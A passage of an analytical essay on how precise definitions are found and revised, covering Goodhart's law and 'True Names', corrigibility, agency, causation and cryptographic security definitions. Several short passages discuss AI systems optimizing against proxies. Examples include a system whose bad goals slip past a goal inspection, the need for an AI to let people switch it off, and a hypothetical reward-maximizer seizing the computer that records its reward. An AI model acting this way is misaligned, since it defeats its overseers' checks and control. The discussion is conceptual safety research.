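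The definition of a True Name is also provisional. One reader objected that robustness to optimization probably results from having the right concept and isn't what makes it right, just as inertia isn't defined as being hard to push. Wentworth largely agreed, though he thought robustness might be a sufficient condition.

People disagree about how much to rely on experiments when testing a definition. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says that once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without checking against reality. A critical comment from the same year, *Many of our most foundational concepts have stemmed from first principles/philosophical/mathematical thinking*, replies that theorists who can't think how an experiment would bear on their work can't discover that their theory is inappropriate.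 Altair's example doesn't really answer this, because it concerns what people could do *after* they had a good definition.

### Objections to the example

Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed at length about whether anyone can achieve zero mutual information. One commenter argued that some slight influence always remains between parts of a physical device, and that no finite sample could rule this out. For example, if you toss two fair coins three times each, both might come up heads, heads, tails. The mutual information estimated from these tosses would be 0.92 bits, even though the coins are independent.

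Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. Suppose that a proxy P is within ε of the true value U everywhere. Let a be the option that maximizes P, and b the option that maximizes U. Then

U(a) ≥ P(a) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε,

so maximizing the proxy costs at most 2ε. Serious failures need a proxy that is far off somewhere, usually in situations unlike the ones in which people checked it.

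The commenter answered that a finite sample doesn't let you approximate mutual information either. Wentworth said that designers don't need a general method for measuring it, just as programmers can avoid infinite loops even though no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop. The commenter objected that a programmer can read the code, while an engineer has only measurements of the device. Someone else suggested a thick enough lead wall, but admitted that this might not be enough against an intelligent adversary.

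Wentworth has the stronger argument about the definition. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that a leak of at most a millionth of a bit can't raise the adversary's chance of guessing the signal by more than about 0.0006. Nearly zero mutual information is therefore nearly as good as zero, while a correlation of exactly zero allowed a leak of 0.92 bits. The engineer still has to show that the leak is that small.

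Another commenter found a gap in the example. Suppose the secret is a random bit, the radio leaks a second random bit, and the equipment's power use is high exactly when the two bits differ. Neither the radio nor the power use alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal it completely. The fix is to require zero mutual information between the secret and *everything* the adversary can observe. That takes a complete list of what the adversary can observe, and designers can leave something off, as happened with the smart cards.

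Several readers wanted more than one example, and Wentworth gave a long list that included temperature, pressure, mass, electric charge, probability and causality, all of which began as vague intuitions. The list shows that people do find robust definitions, but not how often they succeed when they look. The histories behind the first view had the same limitation. Most of the physical definitions have also faced an easier test than the one the radio leak posed, because physical systems aren't selected to make a definition of mass fail.

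The argument also depends on how hard the AI system optimizes. One commenter described a scale from systems that are aligned by default to systems that only True Names could make safe. In between, better training and monitoring might be enough. Another commenter pointed out that the radio example involves an enemy, whereas alignment researchers hope to build a system that is on their side and won't exploit every small flaw.

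### When maximizing a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth works out when Goodhart's law applies. He doesn't discuss True Names, but his results bear on Wentworth's claim that optimization breaks proxies. He builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on several features of the world, a proxy leaves some of them out, and limited resources force trade-offs. In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because reducing an omitted feature frees resources for something the proxy counts.

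In his example, x is happiness, y is beauty, neither can fall below zero, true value is x + y, and resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best point is about (3.32, 3.32), with a value of 6.64. Someone who can't measure beauty and maximizes x alone ends up at about (4.25, 0), with a value of 4.25. They lose value if they started at (3, 3), which was worth 6, but gain slightly if they started at (2, 2), which was worth 4.

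So maximizing a proxy isn't always harmful, and Neth states two conditions under which it is.

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the greatest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

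The example always meets the first condition, but it meets the second when starting from (3, 3) and not when starting from (2, 2). Neth finds both conditions plausible for most things people care about. His results describe the eventual outcome of optimization and don't establish how soon the harm begins.

This supports Wentworth's diagnosis more than his remedy. Neth thinks that people usually can't write down their true values, and the most promising response he finds is to stop optimizing when things get worse, then look for a better proxy. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues measured the effect in experiments and suggest a similar kind of early stopping in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But stopping in time requires people to notice the decline, and Neth admits that this is hard when value depends on things they can't measure. Stopping also requires the AI system to let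 people switch it off.

### Whether alignment's concepts have True Names

Nobody has yet found a True Name for the concepts Wentworth most wanted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes thought the search was "not obviously doomed". But he knew of no concept that would stay clear in every future an AI system could bring about, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other dangerous systems.

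By May 2026 Byrnes was more pessimistic. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he guesses that corrigibility, manipulation and several related concepts have no True Name that would help with alignment. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people say that Bob manipulated Ahmed because they trace the act back to Bob's free will, which they picture as having no causes. But everyone's wishes have causes, including what other people tell them. Byrnes expects an AI system that understood people well to see this, and then to find no firm distinction between giving advice and manipulating.

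He also looks for a substitute definition. One proposal compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. By that test, telling someone a relevant fact is interference, because facts change what people want. Another proposal identifies agents as things that reach predictable ends by unpredictable means. A person brainwashed by an AI into wanting paperclips would still count as an agent if they pursued paperclips cleverly.

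Wentworth replied that a True Name for corrigibility probably does exist. He argued that a general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into subproblems, and that the parts working on these could often do better by taking over other parts. An intelligence whose parts constantly took each other over wouldn't work, so any successful one must contain some solution. He called this argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't show what the solution is. Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. He thought people keep their larger goal in the back of their minds while they work on a smaller one. Wentworth answered that people often lose track of the larger goal. They do, but this weakens his argument, because it suggests that a mind can work fairly well without a clean solution.

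Developers are training models without waiting for the answer. To help train its Claude models, Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document in ordinary English that describes the values it wants them to have. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a post from March 2026, warns that a model and its makers can agree about what is good in today's world and still disagree about the results of a very powerful search. As evidence on the other side, the post notes that models trained on ratings by other AI systems can do better than models trained on human ratings, which would be hard to explain if the systems' grasp of human values were shallow. But this evidence is about ordinary use, and Wentworth's argument is about much stronger optimization.

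### A tool for thinking or a target

A fault in a definition can be useful in a seminar but dangerous in a training objective. Lakatos's pupils used their definitions to think with. The picture frame refuted Euler's formula only because someone happened to consider it, and the fault did no harm before then. An AI system that optimizes for a definition is in effect searching for such counterexamples, because the cases that score highest may be the ones where the definition differs from what was intended.

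This makes the two views more compatible than they first appear. Wentworth's argument shows that people shouldn't let a powerful system optimize for a wrong definition, but it doesn't rule out proving theorems with one, which he does himself.

But a definition can start as a research tool and become a training target. Suppose researchers use a rough definition of "goal" to inspect trained systems for goals they don't want. At that stage, they may learn something from the definition's mistakes. If developers then keep retraining each system until it passes the inspection, they are optimizing against the definition, and may end up with systems whose bad goals the definition doesn't cover.

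## The view that exact definitions should wait

Wentworth wants much better definitions than Lakatos's pupils had, but he and Lakatos both expect people to make progress by writing definitions down. Other researchers doubt that exact definitions of words like "goal" and "agent" would help now. Some want to wait until people know more about AI systems, and others think no single exact definition of such a word will ever be worth having.

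### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would be an extraordinary cat or a new species. The way people have used the word "cat" so far doesn't settle the question. Shapiro (2025) explains in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* that a word has *open texture* if neither its established use nor the facts would determine whether it applies to some possible thing. Waismann's German term meant the "porosity" of concepts, and *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) credits the English phrase to the philosopher William Kneale.

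Vagueness is a different problem from open texture. "Tall" is vague because some people are borderline cases, and a rule that anyone over 180 cm is tall would fix that. According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can write a rule for a case they haven't imagined. Shapiro borrows the example of "mother" from a dictionary of philosophy. Today one woman may provide the egg, another carry the foetus and a third raise the child. Someone who defined "mother" exactly in 1900 could have picked one of the three without noticing there was a choice.

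A term has open texture if its established use leaves some possible cases undecided. Waismann thought mathematical terms were exempt from this, but Shapiro disagrees and cites Lakatos's account of polyhedra as evidence. Euclid defined a solid as whatever has length, breadth and depth, never used that definition in a proof, and still proved theorems about polyhedra. In Shapiro's view, nothing yet determined whether a picture frame was a polyhedron, so later mathematicians had to decide.

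He also discusses "same size". People used to accept two principles about it: a whole is larger than any of its parts, and two collections are the same size exactly when one can pair off their members. These never conflict for finite collections. But one can pair every whole number n with the even number 2n, so by the second principle there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, even though the even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers. Galileo and Leibniz concluded that one can't compare infinite collections for size. Georg Cantor gave up the first principle, and his theory is now standard. In 2009 Paolo Mancosu showed that one can consistently give up the second instead, though the resulting theory is less elegant and needs some arbitrary choices. An early definition of size could have followed either principle and worked for every collection anyone had counted.

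Open texture is a good reason to expect trouble from an early definition, but it doesn't show that waiting helps. Although people had studied polyhedra since antiquity, those shaped like picture frames became a problem only after Euler had stated a general formula that they violate.

### Agency as a cluster of traits

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, looked for an account of agency that would help people predict what advanced AI systems will do. One common account defines an agent as something that maximizes a utility function. Ngo objected that practically any behaviour maximizes *some* utility function. A rock, for instance, maximizes a function that gives one point for each second it behaves like a rock. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as an agent when treating it as one helps people predict its behaviour. Ngo replied that this works only if one already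 knows roughly what goals the system is likely to have.

He proposed six traits instead, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness, meaning that the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it;
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism, which here means choosing plans for their outcomes;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
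- coherence, so that the whole system works towards one plan;
- flexibility in changing the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of the traits on Ngo's list. A satellite navigation system is slightly consequentialist, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. A powerful question-answering system might lack planning or consequentialism. Ngo offered the list as a starting point.

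In a later exchange with Adam Shimi, Ngo said people shouldn't expect a formal definition of agency any more than they expect one of tables or democracy. He preferred to ask which traits make some AI systems dangerous, how those traits interact, and what kinds of training produce them. He has also compared rationality to evolutionary fitness, a concept biologists need even though nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its more basic traits. But that equation would predict fitness rather than define it. Biologists already define fitness by reproductive success and prove theorems about it, so the comparison supports delaying exact definitions less than it seems to.

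*We are confused about agency*, a post about research culture in this field, makes a similar comparison with biological life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution by natural selection, but use many mechanisms, and the post suggests that agency is similar. Commenters replied that someone could have said the same about biology before Darwin, and that the known problems with utility maximization suggest that a better theory exists. The author saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. A field without a unifying theory looks much the same whether or not one exists, so neither side can show that it's right.

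Another difficulty is that "agent" has several meanings. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* pointed out that the standard AI textbook defines the word very broadly, that ethics, finance and psychology use it in other senses, and that something can be an agent in one sense but not another.

Shimi had argued for starting with philosophical intuitions about goal-directedness and turning to arguments about AI risk afterwards. He retracted this in *Atonement for my sins towards deconfusion* and thanked Wentworth for insisting on applications. Ignoring them had slowed him down, he reported, because he kept following tangents without any way to check whether they mattered. He found that he could already learn a lot about the concept from the uses people had for it. For example, a definition should count a system as goal-directed if it tries to preserve itself in order to achieve its goals.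 It should also cover merely competent systems, such as an average chess player, because nobody can build a perfect player. People can write down requirements like these long before they have a definition that meets them, so they can make progress towards a definition while they wait for one.

### Names that carry conclusions

The alignment researcher Alex Turner worries that suggestive words lead people to accept conclusions nobody has argued for. In reinforcement learning, a "reward" is a number that a training algorithm uses to make a system's recent behaviour more or less likely in future. But the word suggests something the system wants, so a reader may assume that a well-trained system will try to get as much reward as possible, perhaps by taking over the computer that records it, although this doesn't follow from the definition. Turner also distrusts "optimal", "agent" and even "power-seeking",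 the subject of his own best-known theorems.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this complaint in 1976. He advised programmers who had named a program's main loop "understand" to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something.

Some readers thought Turner exaggerated the problem. One used "expectation" to mean a weighted average, without imagining that anything was expecting something, and wanted critics to attack bad arguments instead of words. Another took a well-known argument for AI risk and said it would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought the argument depended on the word more than this reader did. This substitution is the same test as McDermott's renaming, and anyone can apply it to a particular argument without first settling how misleading the vocabulary is in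 general.

A third reader recommended asking for an example. Suppose someone says that unbounded optimization leads to taking over the world and, when asked for an example, describes an AI system that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and therefore wants every resource on Earth. A sceptic can then ask whether any real system would want shoes in that way. The reader thought that most people who tried to define "optimization pressure" would give a definition that didn't match how they used the phrase, even if they had been using it sensibly. If so, asking for definitions too early can make a discussion worse.

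*"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses* proposes a different remedy, based on a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin about research on working memory. He argued that cognitive scientists often build philosophically loaded ideas such as volition into "working memory" when they introduce a paper, but then measure something much narrower. If working memory includes volition, the term covers nearly all of thought and explains little. Gomez-Lavin would keep the term but catalogue the working definitions that researchers actually use, so that readers can tell which one a result is about. The post recommends the same for "agency", which may refer to a technical notion from reinforcement learning, one from biology, or one from the philosophy of mind.

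This advice calls for *more* definitions, each for a limited purpose, so it conflicts only with having a single official definition. Turner's advice is similar, because replacing a suggestive word with a long, literal phrase amounts to defining the word.

### Which event caused which?

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried for decades to define *actual causation*, the relation between one particular event and another that it caused. A simple definition is that C caused E if both happened and E would not have happened without C. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, illustrate it with Suzy, who breaks a window by throwing a rock. The definition fails when there is a backup cause. If Billy also throws a rock but Suzy's arrives first, the window would have broken without her throw, so by this definition she didn't cause it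 to break.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more careful definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern alone proposed a third version in 2015, which *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) describes as building on the limitations of the first two. The third is the easiest to state. C is a cause of E if

1. both happened;
2. there are some other facts (possibly none) such that, if they had stayed as they actually were and C had been different, E would not have happened;
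3. no smaller part of C meets the second condition.

To apply this, one writes down how each event depends on the others:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws
Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit
window breaks = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

Billy's rock did not hit the window. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the window doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. If we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits the window whatever else we hold fixed, so his throw was not a cause.

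Suppose that lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire together, and that either would have been enough. Under Halpern's definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the lightning isn't a cause by itself, because the match would have started the fire without it. The cause is the pair, since the fire is prevented only if both are removed. Halpern acknowledges in the paper that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under this definition.

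The 2001 version also let one suppose, within some constraints, that other events had gone differently. In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed that the constraints were too liberal. Say that Ann loads Bob's gun, Bob doesn't fire it, and Carl shoots the prisoner dead with his own gun. If Bob had fired and Carl hadn't, the death would have depended on Ann loading the gun. The 2001 definition therefore counted her loading it as a cause of the death, though that gun played no part. The 2005 version added a condition that the effect must still occur if one makes only some of the supposed changes. If the only change is that Carl doesn't fire, the prisoner lives even though Ann loaded the gun, so her action no longer counts as a cause.

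| Candidate cause | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suzy's earlier throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Lightning, when the match was enough | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned | cause | cause | part of a cause |

In the last case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, an assassin decides not to poison it, and the drinker survives. The drinker survives if there is no poison *or* there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning *or* a match. The equations have the same structure in both cases, but most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire and deny that the antidote saved anyone. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation must involve more than the equations and added information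 about what normally happens. Since people don't normally poison coffee, the possibility of poisoning carries less weight.

Halpern also showed that, under the 2005 definition, a cause can be a combination of events. Under the 2001 definition a cause was always a single event, and the 2005 paper had claimed that this was still true. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz had relied on this property when they worked out how hard it is for a computer to identify causes, so their results didn't automatically carry over to the new definition.

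In 2010 Clark Glymour and colleagues argued that people can't reach an adequate definition by trading proposals and counterexamples. The usual test cases are very simple and make up a tiny fraction of the possible causal structures. If events in a sequence either happen or don't, and each one after the first can depend on the earlier ones in any way, then the second event can follow any of 4 rules, the third any of 16 and the fourth any of 256. Four events therefore allow 16,384 combinations, and five allow more than a billion. Many of these are trivial or equivalent, but nobody has intuitions about more than a few of the rest.

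This is a strong argument against expecting a definition to match every intuition, but a weaker one against a definition meant for a particular purpose. Biologists did well to adopt Carnap's *piscis* even though whales were a counterexample to it. Halpern himself knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it's useful.

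The history gives some support to both sides. Hopkins and Pearl found a fault in the first version after only two years and could trace it to a particular condition, which would have been much harder with an informal account. But after hundreds of papers there is still no agreed definition. The delay doesn't seem to have held other fields back much. Causal models based on equations now dominate the philosophical debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, and epidemiologists and econometricians often take a broadly counterfactual approach to causation without first settling the case of Suzy and Billy.

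### A definition nobody knew they needed

An example from cryptography supports this view less well. *Authenticated encryption* keeps a message secret and also lets the receiver check that it came from the right sender, unaltered. Practitioners had wanted this for decades, but nobody published a definition until 2000. Rogaway thinks this was mainly because nobody noticed there was anything to define. Cryptographers already had definitions of secrecy and of a good *tag*, a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret key so that the receiver can detect forgeries. People assumed they could get both properties simply by encrypting the message and adding a tag.

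There are several ways to combine encryption with an authentication tag, and not all of them work. The definition of a good tag requires only that attackers can't forge it, so a tag can meet the definition and still contain the first letter of the message. If the sender encrypts the message and attaches such a tag, computed from the original text, an eavesdropper can read the first letter from the tag, even though the encryption and the tag are each secure by their own definitions. Computing the tag from the ciphertext avoids this leak.

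Soon after the definition appeared, Charanjit Jutla designed a much faster scheme, and Rogaway says the definition was essential to working out whether the scheme was correct. The US National Security Agency then released its own scheme, dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another group also broke it almost immediately. He believes the agency's designers missed the flaw because they didn't have the definition in mind. This is a guess about other people's thinking, and the definition was already in print, so the episode is better evidence about the risk of ignoring a definition than about the risk of not having one. But he also says that whoever first defines a complicated security goal will usually break all the existing protocols for it without much effort. If that's right, people who wait for a definition may be relying on broken systems in the meantime.

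Ngo and Turner could fairly answer that they know agency lacks a good definition, whereas the cryptographers weren't deliberately putting off a definition. But the cryptographers missed the problem *because* they had good definitions of the two parts. People who study planning, coherence and the other traits of agency separately could make the same mistake if they assume that a system that is safe in each respect is also safe when the traits work together.

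## Do the faults come to light? Definitions of secure encryption

Since 1949 cryptographers have changed their definition of secure encryption several times, usually because someone could point to a leak that the old one allowed. Encryption is therefore a good test of the idea that people find a definition's faults by working with it. It also favours the idea, because many people want to break ciphers and will look for cases that a definition missed.

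### From perfect secrecy to partial information

In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defined *perfect secrecy*. A cipher has it if seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message:

Pr[message = m | ciphertext = c] = Pr[message = m].

Suppose the message is two bits long, the key is two random bits, and the sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1. The ciphertext 01 could then come from any of the four messages, each with a different key, so an eavesdropper learns nothing. If the sender uses one random bit for both positions, 01 can only come from 01 or 10, and the eavesdropper can rule out 00 and 11. In general, if there are fewer keys than messages, an eavesdropper who tries every key on a ciphertext can rule out some messages. Perfect secrecy therefore requires a key as long as the message, and the sender can use it only once.

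This definition describes secrecy correctly, but it is too narrow for most purposes, and public-key encryption can't meet it. In a public-key scheme, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could therefore encrypt every possible message and see which one produces the ciphertext. A definition that public-key schemes can satisfy has to limit the attacker's computing power.

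The first public-key schemes used *trapdoor functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without some secret information. The obvious definition of security is that nobody can feasibly recover the message from the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, raised two objections. A function might be hard to reverse for most numbers but easy to reverse for numbers that encode English sentences. And someone who can't recover the whole message may still recover part of it. They compared this to covering your face with a handkerchief, when your mother will still recognize you and strangers can see your height and hair colour. They wanted to let people play poker over the telephone, where a player who learns only the suit of a hidden card can ruin the game.

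The objection about English sentences makes a theorem of Michael Rabin's less reassuring than it might have been. In his scheme, the ciphertext of a message m is the remainder when m² is divided by N, the product of two large secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can reverse this for 1% of the possible ciphertexts can also factor N, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. The proof relies on each ciphertext having four square roots. For example, 13² and 57² both leave a remainder of 15 when divided by 77, and the difference 57 − 13 = 44 shares the factor 11 with 77. To factor N, you square a random number and ask the codebreaker for a square root of the remainder. Half the time, the root you get back differs from your number in a way that gives you a factor.

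Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that Rabin's proof works only if the codebreaker can decode the squares of random numbers. If real messages are a tiny fraction of all numbers, a codebreaker could read every one of them and still not help you factor N. The codebreaker would almost never have an answer when you sent the square of a random number, and if you sent the square of a real message, you would only get back the message you started with. So Rabin's theorem is true, but it doesn't rule out a codebreaker who can read every message people send.

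Their own definition covers any yes-or-no question that is easy to answer given the message, such as whether it contains an odd number of 1s. If the answer is yes with probability p, and p is at least one half, an attacker can be right with probability p by always guessing yes. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker who sees the ciphertext can do noticeably better than that on any such question. Cryptographers call this *semantic security*.

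No scheme that simply applies a trapdoor function meets this definition. Such a scheme gives each message only one ciphertext, so anyone who sees the ciphertext can tell whether the message encrypts to an even number. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, admits that this isn't an interesting fact, but having only one ciphertext per message also causes practical trouble. An attacker who knows that the message is one of eleven possibilities can encrypt all eleven and compare the results with the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali therefore had the sender toss coins during encryption, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

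### The definition as a game

Goldwasser and Micali gave a second definition, which cryptographers now usually write as a game. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) uses the following version.

1. Someone generates a public key and a secret key, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, x₀ and x₁.
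3. A fair coin toss sets b to 0 or 1, and the attacker receives an encryption of x_b, called the *challenge*.
4. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker's advantage is

Adv = 2 · Pr[the guess is correct] − 1.

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, one who is right 75% of the time has 0.5, and one who is always right has 1. The scheme is secure if every feasible attacker's advantage is negligible. This means that as the key length k grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k. If encryption uses no randomness, the attacker can encrypt x₀, compare the result with the challenge, and win every time. The two messages must have the same length because encryption isn't meant to hide length.

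Andrew Yao proposed a third definition, based on information theory. Sloan found that only minor technical choices kept the three original definitions from being equivalent, and he made them equivalent by changing those choices. He took this as evidence that cryptographers had found the right formalization.

In the same thesis he noted that when the public key is published in advance, the definition protects only messages that someone could feasibly work out from that key, which excludes the secret key itself. In one contrived example, the sender in an otherwise secure scheme first tests whether the message works as the secret key and, if it does, sends it unencrypted. Nobody playing the game can find the secret key, so this rule never comes into play and the scheme still counts as secure. But anyone who encrypts their own secret key gives it away. The case where several people encrypt each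 other's keys in a cycle took much longer to settle. Cash, Green and Hohenberger report in *New Definitions and Separations for Circular Security* that the first counterexample came after 2008, more than twenty years after Sloan's remark, and depends on an unproven assumption.

Sloan's attacker could only listen, but a real one might also send altered ciphertexts to the receiver and learn something from the response. In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung gave the attacker access to a box that decrypts ciphertexts, and in 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the attacker keep using the box after seeing the challenge.

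| Kind of attack | Can the attacker use the box before the challenge? | And after it? | Introduced by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen-plaintext | no | no | Goldwasser and Micali, 1982 |
| Non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext | yes | no | Naor and Yung, 1990 |
| Adaptive chosen-ciphertext | yes | yes, but not on the challenge itself | Rackoff and Simon, 1991 |

Bellare and colleagues built an artificial scheme that shows how much the extra access matters. The sender encrypts the message, then encrypts a copy with every bit flipped, and sends both parts. The receiver decrypts the first part and ignores the second. If the underlying scheme is secure against non-adaptive attacks, so is this one. But an attacker who still has the box after the challenge can swap the two parts and submit the result, which the rules allow because it is a new ciphertext. The box returns the flipped message, and the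 attacker flips the bits back.

They conceded that this kind of attack looks artificial if taken literally, since it is odd for an attacker to have a box that decrypts every ciphertext except the one that matters. They defended the definition because a similar situation arises in key-exchange protocols, and because schemes that meet it are harder to misuse. The rule against decrypting that one ciphertext was also less clear than it looked. It can be stated in several ways, and Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2009), in *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA*, found that they don't all give the same notion of security for public-key encryption. By then the definition was 18 years old and standard.

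### An attack that people thought was theoretical

In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* noted that many people regarded such attacks as only a theoretical weakness, and showed that one was practical against SSL 3.0, a protocol for secure internet connections. A server would not give the attacker a decrypted message, but it did send an error message if the decrypted message had the wrong format. That gave the attacker one bit of information per ciphertext, and about a million ciphertexts were typically enough to recover a message.

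A definition that excluded this attack had existed for years, but the popular encryption standard that SSL used didn't meet it. Theorists had corrected the definition by giving the attacker more power than seemed realistic, well before anyone showed that the correction mattered in practice. Some implementations stayed vulnerable long after 1998. Asecuritysite's *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) explains that TLS 1.3, a successor to SSL that appeared in 2018, removed this way of sending keys.

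### Proof, attack, repair, proof, attack

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) traces attempts to prove that TLS's encryption of ordinary traffic was secure. In this part of TLS's history, people did have a suitable definition and a proof.

TLS 1.0, from 1999, attached an authentication tag to each message and then encrypted the result with a block cipher, using a method called CBC. A block cipher handles only whole blocks, so the sender fills the last block with *padding*. CBC also needs a starting value for each message.

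In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that tagging a message and then encrypting it with CBC is secure, and he assured readers that current implementations were safe. His model had no padding, and it gave every message a fresh random starting value, which TLS 1.0 did not. In 2003 Brice Canvel and colleagues published an attack that used the padding. A server might reject an altered message because either the padding or the tag was wrong. An attacker who could tell which, for example by timing the reply, could work out part of the original message.

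In 2006, TLS 1.1 included a repair. If the padding was wrong, the server now treated the message as if it had no padding, and rejected it later when the tag failed. The timing still differed slightly, but people thought the difference was too small to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved that TLS 1.1 met a new definition of security, but warned that the proof might not apply if attackers could learn why a server had rejected a message. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan showed that attackers could learn this from the difference in timing. Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo had also attacked TLS 1.0 in 2011 through its starting values, the other detail that Krawczyk had simplified ten years earlier. TLS 1.3 dropped CBC.

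These attacks left both theorems true of their models, but neither theorem applied to the protocol people were using. A reader could have compared Krawczyk's model with the TLS specification and seen that the model left out the padding, and Paterson's group stated their assumption openly. But people didn't know how much these details mattered. It is hard to say how much the delay harmed users, because the published attacks came from researchers, and a criminal who had found one earlier would have had no reason to announce it.

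The encryption that replaced CBC in TLS 1.3 came from a change in the definition of encryption. In 1997 Phillip Rogaway, Mihir Bellare and two colleagues had adapted Goldwasser and Micali's definition to private-key encryption. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) gives three reasons why their definition fell short. Users, including the designers of the login system Kerberos, assumed that encryption would also detect tampering. They often needed to authenticate something they couldn't encrypt, such as the address on a network packet. And the definition relied on random bits, which programmers often fail to generate properly. Between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and others developed authenticated encryption into a definition that deals with all three problems. It covers tampering, authenticates unencrypted data sent with the message, and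 replaces the random bits with any value that the sender never uses twice, such as a counter.

The faults of the 1997 definition came to light because people kept misusing schemes that satisfied it, not because a counterexample refuted it. Rogaway recalls that if someone in the mid-1990s had shown him a scheme that also detected tampering, he might have told them not to call it encryption.

### Faults in definitions of keys and signatures

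Rackoff's counterexample exposed only one fault in Rogaway and Bellare's definition for protocols that distribute session keys, the temporary keys for a single conversation. Rogaway regretted another choice almost immediately, the definition's method of *partnering*, or identifying the two parties who share a key.

The definition lets the attacker learn the keys of other sessions, because losing one key shouldn't endanger the rest. But the two parties to a conversation hold the same key, so an attacker could ask one party for it and then recognize it when testing the other. The definition has to forbid this, so it must specify which parties are partners. Bellare and Rogaway's first paper treated two parties as partners if the messages they had sent and received matched. This worked, but it seemed to depend on irrelevant details. Their next paper required only that *some* rule for identifying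 partners exist, which was hard to explain and use. In a later version, each session has an explicit identifier.

Rogaway holds that early errors in a good definition "don't greatly diminish the value of the contribution". His own case supports this. Every revision kept the central idea, that an attacker shouldn't be able to tell the real key from a random one, and researchers later used the framework to analyse Kerberos and TLS. But he was judging his own work, and the claim is close to circular, since people would hardly call a definition good if its errors had made it useless.

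Other definitions of this kind have had gaps. Koblitz and Menezes point out that a widely accepted one, by Ran Canetti and Krawczyk, doesn't cover a thief who steals Alice's key and uses it to impersonate Bob *to Alice*. Some protocols that satisfy the definition allow this attack.

A definition can also become inadequate when people find new uses for what it defines. In 1984 Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest defined a digital signature scheme as secure if nobody can forge a signature on a new message. They saw digital signatures as a replacement for handwritten ones, where nobody has a reason to claim someone else's signature as their own. But suppose players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers, and Alice wins. Under some schemes that meet the 1984 definition, Bob can create a key of his own that makes Alice's signature look like his, and claim the prize before she does.

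In 2015, 31 years after the definition appeared, someone found that this trick would have worked against a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, an organization that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for any website and then intercepted its traffic. The developers fixed the protocol before they deployed it.

### Definitions that everything or nothing satisfies

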